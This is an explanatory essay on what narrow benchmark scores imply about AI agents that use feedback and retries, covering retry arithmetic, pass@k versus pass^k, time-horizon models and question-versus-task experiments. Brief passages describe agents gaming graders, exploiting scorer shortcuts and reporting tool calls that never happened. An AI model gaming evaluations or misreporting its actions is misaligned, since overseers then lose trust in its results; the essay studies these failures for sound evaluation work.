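# What Narrow Test Scores Say About AI Agents That Can Explore and Adapt

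## Standalone questions, multi-step web tasks, and the inference between them

Researchers test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad ways. They ask a model questions one at a time and mark the answers, or they connect it to software such as a web browser and check whether it completes a task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes the question-and-answer test as the main method for earlier models, with multi-step tests becoming more common as models improved. A model sometimes gets a question wrong and then completes a web task that seems to contain the same question, so it is hard to know what a low or high score implies about practical work.

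An invented clinic's booking page offers new patients four slots: Tuesday at 14:30 for an hour, Wednesday at 16:00 for half an hour, Thursday at 15:30 for 45 minutes, and Saturday at 16:00 for an hour. A first visit must fall on a weekday, start at 15:00 or later, and last at least 45 minutes. Only the Thursday slot meets all three requirements.

Someone pastes the slots and the rules into a prompt and asks a model which slot to book. The model overlooks the slot's length and answers Wednesday, which scores zero. The same person then gives the model control of a browser and tells it to make the booking on the clinic's site. The model makes the same mistake and clicks Wednesday, but the site rejects the choice with a message that first visits need at least 45 minutes. The model then clicks Thursday, and the clinic ends up with a valid reservation in its database.

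### Agents, harnesses and feedback

The pasted question is a *standalone question*. A *narrow test* is a set of such questions, each short, self-contained, answered once and scored without any interaction. Well-known examples are GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems, and MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects.

An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly observes an environment, chooses an action and sees the result. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, treat this closed loop as the defining feature. It separates an agent from a single model call, and also from a fixed automation script that carries on regardless of what the page returns. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, write the loop down formally. Simplified to one agent, it is:

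$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

The history $h_t$ starts as the task description. The language model supplies the decision function $\pi$, which maps the history to an action $\alpha_t$. The environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$, and $\oplus$ appends both the action and the observation to the history. At the clinic, $\alpha_0$ is the click on Wednesday and $o_0$ is the rejection. The model is the same at the second click, but its input $h_1$ now includes a sentence stating the rule it broke. The standalone question is this loop cut off after $\alpha_0$. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) accordingly treats a single model call as a degenerate case of an agent, with one answer and no external action.

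The rejection message is *feedback*, any signal from the environment that shows whether an action worked. The switch to Thursday is *adaptation*, a change of plan or answer in response to what the environment returned. *Exploration* is any action an agent takes to find out how the environment works or where information is, such as opening the clinic's page on first visits before choosing anything. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Thinking vs. Doing* of an agent that reasons at length about one hotel and misses a better one it would have found by browsing. On their account, an agent can get new information by taking another step in the environment, but not by thinking longer about what it already has.

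*When Should Agents Think?* (2026) trains an agent to reason only at the steps that call for it, and reports a real run roughly similar to the clinic example. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory that agents operate through text commands, the agent had to make violet paint. It inferred that it needed red and blue, then tried to pick up the liquid directly, but the environment rejected the action. It poured the paint into a glass cup and finished without further trouble. The agent had already worked out the colours, and the feedback corrected its belief about how the laboratory works. In the clinic example, feedback replaces the agent's own reasoning, which makes scores harder to interpret.

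A model cannot click anything on its own. It acts through a *harness*, the software that supplies its tools, memory, page descriptions and limits. At the clinic, the harness turns the page into a form the model can read, converts the model's output into a click, passes the rejection back, and ends the run when the agent uses up its *step budget*, the maximum number of actions it may take. (An evaluation harness is different software, which sets the tasks and grades the results.) Definitions of the harness vary. Guo and colleagues divide it into six parts. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a tool interface; management of what enters the model's context; and controls such as limits and checks. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists eight, and notes that the boundary between harness and model is not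 always sharp because developers train models with particular harnesses.

Anthropic points out that an agent's score reflects both the model and the harness. Comparing a narrow test score with an agent's success rate therefore means comparing two different systems, apart from any question about reasoning. Small choices in the harness can matter a good deal. The harness that Shen and colleagues used keeps the agent's past actions but only the three most recent observations, so after several more clicks the agent could still see that it had clicked Wednesday but not the rejection message. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey-filling agent whose harness reads the page's markup to work out which inputs each field accepts. The harness prevents some errors and adds failed actions to the history so that the model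 plans again.

The last term is the *run record*, the full log of the agent's observations, actions and stated reasons in one attempt. Anthropic calls this a transcript and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the clinic example, the outcome is one Thursday reservation. A model that worked out Thursday at once would produce the same outcome, as would one that clicked on slots at random without reading the rules, but a reader can use the run record to tell these cases apart.

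### Which tasks need interaction

A task can take place on a website without needing an agent's ability to react. Kim and colleagues offer a criterion, which extends earlier work on agent benchmarks. A task counts as agentic when the best interactive policy beats the best single-pass answer by more than a set margin:

$$\frac{V_{\text{loop}} - V_{\text{once}}}{V_{\text{loop}}} > \delta$$

$V_{\text{loop}}$ is the highest average success that any interactive policy $\pi$ can reach on the task. $V_{\text{once}}$ is the highest that any single-pass function $g$ can reach, where $g$ receives the task and answers at once. The ratio is the share of the best interactive result that interaction adds. The margin $\delta$ can differ from task to task. Kim and colleagues also require three properties of an agentic benchmark: later actions depend on earlier observations, critical information stays hidden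 until the agent looks for it, and the agent has to revise its beliefs as evidence comes in.

Suppose the agent always ends with a valid booking, and single answers pick the right slot 40% of the time. The left-hand side of the criterion is then (1 − 0.4)/1 = 0.6, so the booking is agentic for any margin below 0.6. But the formula takes the maximum over every possible single-pass function, and some function picks Thursday, because the prompt contains all four slots and all three rules. On that reading, the gap is zero and the booking is not an agentic task.

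Suppose the site instead shows a slot's length only after a click. Tuesday and Saturday can still be ruled out, but nothing in the prompt distinguishes Wednesday from Thursday. If each is equally likely to be the one that is long enough, the best single answer is right half the time, and the gap is 0.5 no matter how capable the model is.

Kim and colleagues partly anticipate the difficulty. They describe "agentic" as relative to current models. A tester could turn GSM8K into an agentic task by supplying a calculator, though current models do not need one, and software repairs that take many steps today may later take a single pass. This suggests a looser reading of $g$ as whatever current models can do in a single pass, which is probably more useful in practice. However, this reading does not distinguish between two sources of the gap. Interaction can supply information that the prompt lacked,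 or it can make up for a deduction that the model fails to carry out. A wrong answer to the standalone question might reveal something about the model's reasoning about lengths if the prompt contains everything needed, but it reveals nothing about that reasoning if the site hides the lengths.

### From failing, and from passing

People who read test scores draw two inferences about the task from the model's answer to the question. The first is that a model that got the slot question wrong cannot make the booking. This is the *rule-out inference*, and it appeals to safety assessors, who would like a failed test to show that a model lacks some dangerous ability. The second is that a model that correctly picked Thursday can make the booking.

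The rule-out inference takes two steps, from the wrong answer to a missing ability and from the missing ability to a failed task. Both can go wrong. A question about a car wash shows how the first step can fail. A Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car, and all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a complete system that answered "drive" while every standalone model tested said "walk". A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports pass rates of 0%, 30% and 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a version of the question under three different prompts, run twenty times each. The prompt that scored 100% contained only an instruction to reason in a structured way, and the other two embedded that same instruction in a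 larger production prompt.

One question on one model cannot show how common such swings are. Still, most readers would wrongly conclude from twenty failures out of twenty that the model lacked the ability. Anthropic's guide similarly advises that when a frontier model never succeeds at an agent task over many trials, the task is usually broken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over a hundred independent experts, concludes more generally that results depend so heavily on the chosen examples and prompts that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something.

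A model can lack an ability and still complete the task, as in the clinic example. Even if the model cannot consider three constraints at once under any prompt, it still books the appointment.

A model that answers a standalone question correctly may still fail a multi-step web task. It may have memorised the answer from its training data, or the task may demand more than the ability the question tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, notes that a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's entire task and that laboratory tests often overestimate practical usefulness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and the real-world tasks they do reliably. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) adds failures specific to agents,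 such as skipping a mandatory tool call or reporting one that never happened, though he writes from a company whose software tests for these failures.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, consider a task valid when an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the capability that the task targets. Shortcuts break the "only if" because agents without the capability can succeed, and impossible tasks break the "if" because agents with the capability still fail. By this standard, the clinic's site is a valid test of whether an agent can book appointments there, but a bad test of reasoning about constraints, because its rejection messages let an agent succeed without that reasoning.

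### How a failed question and a completed task can coexist

There are at least six ways for the clinic's two results to occur together.

1. Feedback replaces deduction. The site rejects wrong slots, so the agent can reach Thursday by elimination, and with four slots even blind guessing needs at most four clicks if it never repeats one.
2. The environment displays the answer somewhere. The page might grey out the slots that new patients cannot take, or its markup might label the valid one.
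3. A tool does the reasoning. The agent sets the site's filters to weekdays, 15:00 onwards and 45 minutes, and the site's software returns the single match.
4. The task never required the answer. Perhaps the site treats any slot as a request, and a receptionist settles the time by telephone.
5. The scorer accepted a *shortcut*, a way to score as successful without doing what the task's designers intended. A scorer that only looks for the word "confirmed" in the agent's last message would pass a run that booked nothing.
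6. The standalone question was a poor test. Its wording may have left the 45-minute rule ambiguous, or the testers may have put too little into *elicitation*, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget and training.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes two kinds of cheating. "Solution contamination" occurs when a model accesses information that improperly reveals a task's solution, and "grader gaming" occurs when it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. Using a greyed-out slot on a real booking page as a clue is neither, since anyone who uses the site can see it.

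The two results mean very different things depending on which explanation holds. If the agent succeeded because of feedback, a visible answer or a filter, it made a real booking, even if the model can't make the deduction, and it could plausibly do so again on a similar site. If the scorer accepted a shortcut, nobody has shown that the agent can book anything. If the question was flawed, the model may have been able to make the deduction all along. More than one explanation can apply to the same run, as when an agent uses the date filter and then finds the right length after the site rejects others.

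Even a real success may not generalize to other tasks. The clinic's site could reject Wednesday only because it contained the rules. If the 45 minutes had been the patient's own requirement, given to the agent but not listed on the site, the site would have accepted Wednesday and shown a confirmation page, and the agent would have had no signal to try again.

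## The arithmetic of retries and feedback

Suppose a web task has eight steps, and a model answers each step's question correctly half the time when asked it on its own, so it scores 50% on a narrow test of such questions. We can infer almost nothing from that score about how often the model will complete the task, because that also depends on what happens after a wrong answer.

If a single error ends the run, and the steps succeed independently with probability $p$, an agent gets through all $n$ steps with probability

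$$p^n$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 8$ this is 0.4%, or one run in 256. Now suppose the agent may try each step up to $k$ times, and the site accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. A step fails only if all $k$ tries fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the agent completes the task with probability

$$\left(1-(1-p)^k\right)^n$$

With four tries per step, each step succeeds 93.75% of the time and the whole task about 60% of the time, even though the model's individual answers are no better than before.

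Most of the gain comes from keeping the steps already completed. Four tries at each of eight steps take at most 32 actions. An agent could also spend 32 actions on four complete runs, starting over each time and learning only at the end whether the run had worked. The chance that at least one of those runs succeeds is 1.6%.

The 60% estimate is a little low, because many sites limit only the total number of actions, not the tries at each step. An agent that can spend 32 actions wherever it needs them fails only if fewer than eight succeed, so it finishes 99.9% of the time. With 16 actions, it still finishes about 60% of the time.

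### Repeated, silent and irreversible errors

These calculations assume that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. A model that always solves half of the step types and never solves the other half would also score 50% on the narrow test, but retries would not help it. If each of the eight steps is equally likely to be of either kind, the agent finishes only when all eight are solvable, which is 0.4% of the time no matter how often it retries.

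In a milder version, the model is right 90% of the time on half the step types and 10% on the rest. Four tries raise those figures to 99.99% and 34%, an average of 67%, and the agent completes the eight-step task about 4% of the time. Any spread in accuracy around the same average makes retries less effective, because the agent uses up its tries on the hard steps and still fails them.

Repeated runs of the same task give some evidence on how strongly real errors repeat. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has agents attempt the same software tasks several times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calculates that all of an agent's runs on a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time if the runs were independent and the agent's chances depended only on how long the task takes a human. The runs actually agreed 83% of the time, so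 an agent that fails one of these tasks tends to fail it again. But METR's agents began each run afresh, without the information that a rejection message provides, so the 83% probably overstates how often an agent would repeat an error after being told about it.

Feedback can also be missing. Suppose the site accepts a wrong answer with probability $f$, as the clinic's site would if the 45 minutes were the patient's own requirement. Each try then has three possible results. The answer is right with probability $p$. It is wrong and the site catches it with probability $r = (1-p)(1-f)$, in which case the agent tries again. Otherwise it is wrong and the site accepts it, and the agent moves on without knowing. To succeed on the $j$-th try, the agent needs $j-1$ caught errors followed by a right answer, which has probability $p\,r^{j-1}$. Adding these up over $k$ tries gives the success rate for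 one step:

$$\frac{p\,(1-r^k)}{1-r}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $f = 0.2$, $r$ is 0.4 and each step succeeds 81% of the time with four tries. The success rate on the eight-step task falls from 60% to about 19%. A larger step budget barely helps, because even unlimited retries give only 83% per step and 23% for the task. Making the site stricter helps much more. With $f = 0.05$, four tries per step raise the task's success rate to about 45%.

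Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) saw something consistent with this when they read failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the study behind METR's data. Newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which often repeated the failed action, but agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback loops.

Some steps, such as sending an email or paying a non-refundable deposit, can't be undone, so the agent gets only one try and even perfect feedback comes too late to help. If one of the eight steps is irreversible, the 60% drops to 32%, and if four are, it drops to 5%. The agent can raise its chances on these steps by exploring beforehand.

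In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), Tran-Truong and Le turn this arithmetic into a general method. They sort the steps of a run into a small number of states, count how often agents move from one state to another, and treat success and fatal failure as states that a run never leaves. A run can continue after a caught error, but a silent error can lead to fatal failure. They use the counts to calculate the chance of success within any given number of steps. On held-out runs from seven controlled setups, predicted and observed success differed by at most about five percentage points. They have not yet tested the method on raw logs from real agent benchmarks.

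### What guessing can achieve

Attempts are also not independent when the agent rules out options that have failed, and this time the effect helps the agent. If a step offers four options and the agent guesses without repeating a rejected one, it is equally likely to find the right option on the first, second, third or fourth click, so it needs 2.5 clicks on average. It always finishes eight such steps within 32 clicks, and takes 20 on average. With one try per step, it would finish all eight about once in 65,000 runs.

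Completing such a task may therefore show only that the agent can operate the page, recognise a rejection and remember what it has already clicked. The number of clicks is more informative, because an agent that worked out every answer would need only eight.

Guessing is impractical when there are many options. On a calendar with 365 selectable days, guessing takes 183 clicks on average to find one date, and most harnesses would end the run well before that. An agent that finds the date in three clicks must have used reasoning or information from the page.

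### Repeating whole runs: pass@k and pass^k

When testers repeat a whole task $k$ times, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced *pass@k* for code generation. It suits settings where tests can pick out the one working program from many. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced *pass^k* to measure reliability.

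For one task that an agent completes with probability $q$ per run, and with independent runs,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = q^k$$

Pass@k and pass^k both equal $q$ when $k = 1$, but they diverge quickly as $k$ grows. The agent that completes the eight-step task 60% of the time has a pass@8 of 99.9% and a pass^8 of 1.7%. Eight runs will almost always produce at least one good result, which is enough for someone who can recognise it, but the agent will almost never make eight correct bookings in a row.

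Testers don't know $q$ and have to estimate it. From $m$ runs with $c$ successes, the usual unbiased estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k:\; 1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k:\; \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

which testers then average over tasks. Six successes in ten runs give a pass@4 of 99.5% and a pass^4 of 7.1%. Putting 0.6 straight into the simpler formulas would give 97.4% and 13.0%. Chen and colleagues warned that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k, and for pass^k the error goes the other way. The estimates also need attempts that are independent draws. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to the practice of computing pass@k from the number of test cases that a single program passes, since those are not separate attempts at anything.

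The gap between pass@k and pass^k depends on how an agent's errors are spread over tasks. If an agent always completes 60% of the tasks and never completes the rest, both measures are 60% for every $k$. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer-service tests in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. This ratio is 1 for the first agent and 0.36 for an agent with a 60% chance of completing each task. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of their tasks and that its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

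### The compounding-error argument

A well-known argument that language models cannot do long tasks also uses the formula $p^n$. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it in a 2023 debate with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The argument assumes that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the model never corrects an error. Under those assumptions, a model with a 99% chance of success per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 runs.

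Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, keep both assumptions and read the formula in the other direction. The number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

rounded up. For $s = 0.5$, a model with 99% step accuracy reaches 69 steps and one with 99.9% reaches 693. On a narrow test the second model would score less than one point higher, which looks like stagnation, yet it can do tasks ten times as long.

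The other way to answer the argument is to drop the assumption that errors are final. With reliable feedback, the step success rate after retries is what compounds. At $p = 0.5$, overall success falls to 50% after one step with a single try, after about 11 steps with four tries, and after about 710 steps with ten. With $f = 0.2$, it falls below 50% by the fourth step no matter how many retries the agent has. So the argument is sound for errors that nobody catches, but we can infer little from it about tasks where the environment catches nearly all of them. An agent's success on a long task depends less on its error rate than on its rate of undetected errors, which a narrow test doesn't measure.

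Sinha and colleagues also tested models without any feedback. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned integers to five-letter words. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were near-perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were also nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. They had trouble maintaining the total while looking up new values, so a score on the separate operations would have given the wrong $p$.

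Step accuracy also fell as the task went on, whereas the formula assumes a constant $p$. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, even when they scored that turn only on whether it correctly updated the previous total. They call this *self-conditioning*. Models with over 200 billion parameters performed well with a long error-free history, but still did worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect.

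Self-conditioning could undermine retries, because an agent on its fourth try has three failures in its history. If accuracy fell from 50% on the first try to 40%, 30% and 20% on the next three (invented figures), the eight-step task would succeed 23% of the time instead of 60%. It's unclear how far the effect carries over to web tasks, because a rejection message identifies an error, and the running-total experiment had no such signal. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes in a loop. They concede that judging whether a step was correct is partly subjective in such tasks.

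### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same arithmetic to METR's results. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human, and an agent's *50% time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, like a radioactive atom that may decay at any moment. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

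$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, or half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under the model, the horizon for 80% success should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% success about one seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

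Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference looks weak, because the curve shows how often failures become final, not how many errors the agent made and repaired. For example, an agent with four tries per step and perfect feedback succeeds with probability $0.9375^n$, which is also an exponential curve with a constant failure rate, yet it recovers from seven out of eight of its first-try errors.

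Human results fit the model less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant rate would put them near 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but added that a mixture of more and less able people could produce the same pattern.

### Tests of the constant failure rate

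The reliability prediction failed first. Kwa and colleagues reported 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, where a constant rate implies about three times. Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to Ord's model:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^\kappa}$$

The scale $\lambda$ sets how long tasks can be before success drops off. The failure rate is constant if the shape $\kappa$ is 1, falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1, and rises if $\kappa$ is above 1. Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the assumption of a constant rate.

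A falling failure rate may mean that agents recover from mistakes as they learn how a task works, but a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, where a constant rate would predict 25% for two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to drop from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, although it never changes for any individual task. This is the same correlated-errors problem, which Ord raised in a footnote to the original paper.

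Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot settle the question, however precisely METR measures them, because tasks with constant or even rising failure rates can also produce them. Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. If a task's failure rate is constant, succeeding at it twice is as likely as succeeding once at an equally hard task of twice the length. This also holds on average for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. With constant failure rates, requiring two successes would therefore halve the 50% horizon, and requiring four would cut it to a quarter. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes shortened the horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. Within Zhao's model, a factor below four means that the failure rate rises as the task goes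 on, the opposite of what Hamilton's curves seemed to show.

Zhao's own estimates also suggest this, but not firmly. In METR's first data release, all five of the most capable models showed a rising rate. In the second release, nine of ten did in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human participants. Where the rate does rise, agents may be accumulating errors, or the difficulty of a task may grow faster than the time a human needs for it. Zhao concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths can distinguish between these explanations.

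The running-total experiment is one of these, and its step accuracy fell. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) is another, though it is a single-author study of older models on synthetic tasks. In one task, an agent follows a chain of links and can see each link only after inspecting the one before. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time on chains of eight links. With a constant failure rate, it would have succeeded 76% of the time on chains of sixteen, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Across all the tasks, a constant-rate curve was still the best of three candidate shapes in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, even though step accuracy within long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. A curve of success against length can evidently look close to constant-rate even when the agent gets worse as it works.

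## Experiments that give the same problem with and without feedback

Feedback and retries can in principle help a model that often answers wrongly succeed, but only experiments can show how often they do. The most direct experiment would be to take a logic question that a model fails on its own, build it into a web task, and see whether the same model completes the task. Nobody appears to have published that experiment. The closest experiments either pose the same problem both as a question and as a task in a simulated world, or ask a question once and then let the model retry with outside feedback.

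A score can rise in these experiments because the model gets more attempts, because the feedback contains information the model lacked or overlooked, or because a checker or tool does some of the reasoning. All three apply to the clinic's rejection message. The agent gets a second attempt, it learns which rule it broke, and the site has already checked the slot against that rule.

### The same items as questions and as tasks

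*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can keep track of what other people believe. In the question version, a model read a short story about people and objects moving between rooms, then answered questions such as which room one character thinks another is in. In the task version, the model had to create the same beliefs by moving the people and objects itself. For example, to make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is at reception, the model could bring her and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception.

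False beliefs featured in 440 of the items. GPT-5 failed 102 of these as questions but completed 74 of the same 102 as tasks, so concluding from a failed question that it could not do the task would have been wrong 73% of the time. It completed 82% of the items it had passed as questions, so a failed question made a failed task only slightly more likely. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures on the questions were more informative, since it completed 31% of the items it had failed as questions and 52% of those it had passed. For that model, the more common mistake would have been to conclude from a correct answer that it could do the task, since it failed 172 tasks after answering the matching questions correctly.

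It's unclear why GPT-5 did so well on the items it had failed. Some of it may be luck, because the comparison uses only one result per item in each version. An item also counted as passed only if the model answered all of its questions correctly, and a goal that combined two beliefs could have five questions. The agent could choose its own sequence of moves, which may have been simpler than the story. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at problems in that format. They did not vary the feedback, so the 74 reversals show that a failed question can be a poor predictor of performance on a task, but not that feedback caused the success.

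### Planning puzzles with an external checker

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) added feedback to questions that a model had already failed. Their main puzzle was Blocksworld, in which the player rearranges three to five coloured blocks into a required stack and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. GPT-4 saw one worked example and then wrote a complete plan. It solved 34% of 600 puzzles, while 39 of 50 human participants solved the one puzzle they were each given. On Logistics, a puzzle about moving packages by truck and plane, GPT-4 solved 14%.

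Valmeekam and colleagues then took 50 Blocksworld puzzles and 50 Logistics puzzles that GPT-4 had failed and checked its plans with VAL, a program that follows a plan step by step and identifies any action that breaks the rules. They sent VAL's error report back to GPT-4 and asked for a new plan, up to 15 times. With this feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of the Blocksworld puzzles and 70% of the Logistics puzzles. The puzzles it solved took between three and four rounds of feedback on average.

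Another test used a disguised Blocksworld with the same rules but misleading names: picking up a block became "attack" and unstacking one became "feast". VAL can check these plans just as accurately, yet GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems it had first failed. Accurate error reports evidently don't help much unless the model can use them to make better plans.

This experiment did not show whether GPT-4 needed the error reports or just the extra tries. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) separated these effects in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 100 puzzles of each of four kinds, including the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, where no two connected points may share a colour. In some conditions, a reliable checker told GPT-4 when its answer was wrong, and in some of these it also identified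 the first error. In another condition, they repeated the original question with no record of earlier tries, stopping if the checker accepted an answer. The table gives the share of puzzles solved, with up to 15 rounds in each condition that allowed retries.

| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 as its own checker | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | 15 fresh tries with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
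| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Fresh tries account for most of the improvement on every type of puzzle. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little as long as the checker is reliable. That seems right for three of the types, but not for Blocksworld. There, identifying the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, far more than chance would produce with 100 puzzles. Perhaps error reports help more in Blocksworld because they show where a plan goes wrong, and the steps before that point may still be good.

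More attempts did not help without a checker. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers, the scores were within two points of those from a single attempt. GPT-4 usually could not replace the checker either. When it reviewed its own answers on graph colouring, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. The gain from retries therefore depends on a program that can recognise a right answer, and recognising one is part of the reasoning.

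GPT-4 must also have kept failing many of the same graph colouring puzzles. Fifteen independent tries at each puzzle, with a 16% chance of success per try, would have solved about 93% of them, but GPT-4 solved 40%.

Stechly and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles with many possible answers, so their results don't show how much ruling out wrong answers could help an agent on a page with few options, such as the clinic's.

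### Self-correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, isolated the effect of telling a model when to stop. They asked a model a question, had it review its own answer, and had it answer again using that review. In one condition, they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

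| GPT-4's score on | One answer | Answer key ends the process | No answer key, two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The answer key prevented the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, though it gave no information about what was wrong with an answer. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K more often than it corrected wrong ones. On CommonSenseQA, a single review cut GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so a request to reconsider may push the model towards one of them. The GPT-4 results come from samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA, so the smaller differences in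 the table could be due to chance. But the scores of all four models tested fell on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA.

Huang and colleagues also found a case in which the apparent benefit of feedback came from an incomplete first prompt. Earlier researchers had reported that self-correction helped on CommonGen-Hard, a constrained writing task, but their feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the missing instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. A tester who saw only the first pair of scores might wrongly credit the model with learning from feedback.

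### Code that the model can run

In programming, a model can get feedback by running its code. *InterCode* (2023) tested models on SQL, the language for querying databases, and Bash, a language for operating a computer from the command line. In one condition, only the model's first piece of code counted. In the other, the model ran its code, saw the result and could try again, for up to ten turns, until the scorer accepted its work. GPT-4's success rate rose from 9.1% with one turn to 73.7% with up to ten on SQL, and from 34.0% to 48.5% on Bash.

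Part of the large SQL gain came from finding information the question left out. The model didn't know how the database was laid out, so its first query was partly a guess. With ten turns, it could look up the tables before it answered. Most of the initial 91% failure rate therefore can't be evidence of poor reasoning. But models still benefited greatly from trying out queries when they had the full layout from the start, so missing information doesn't explain all of the gain.

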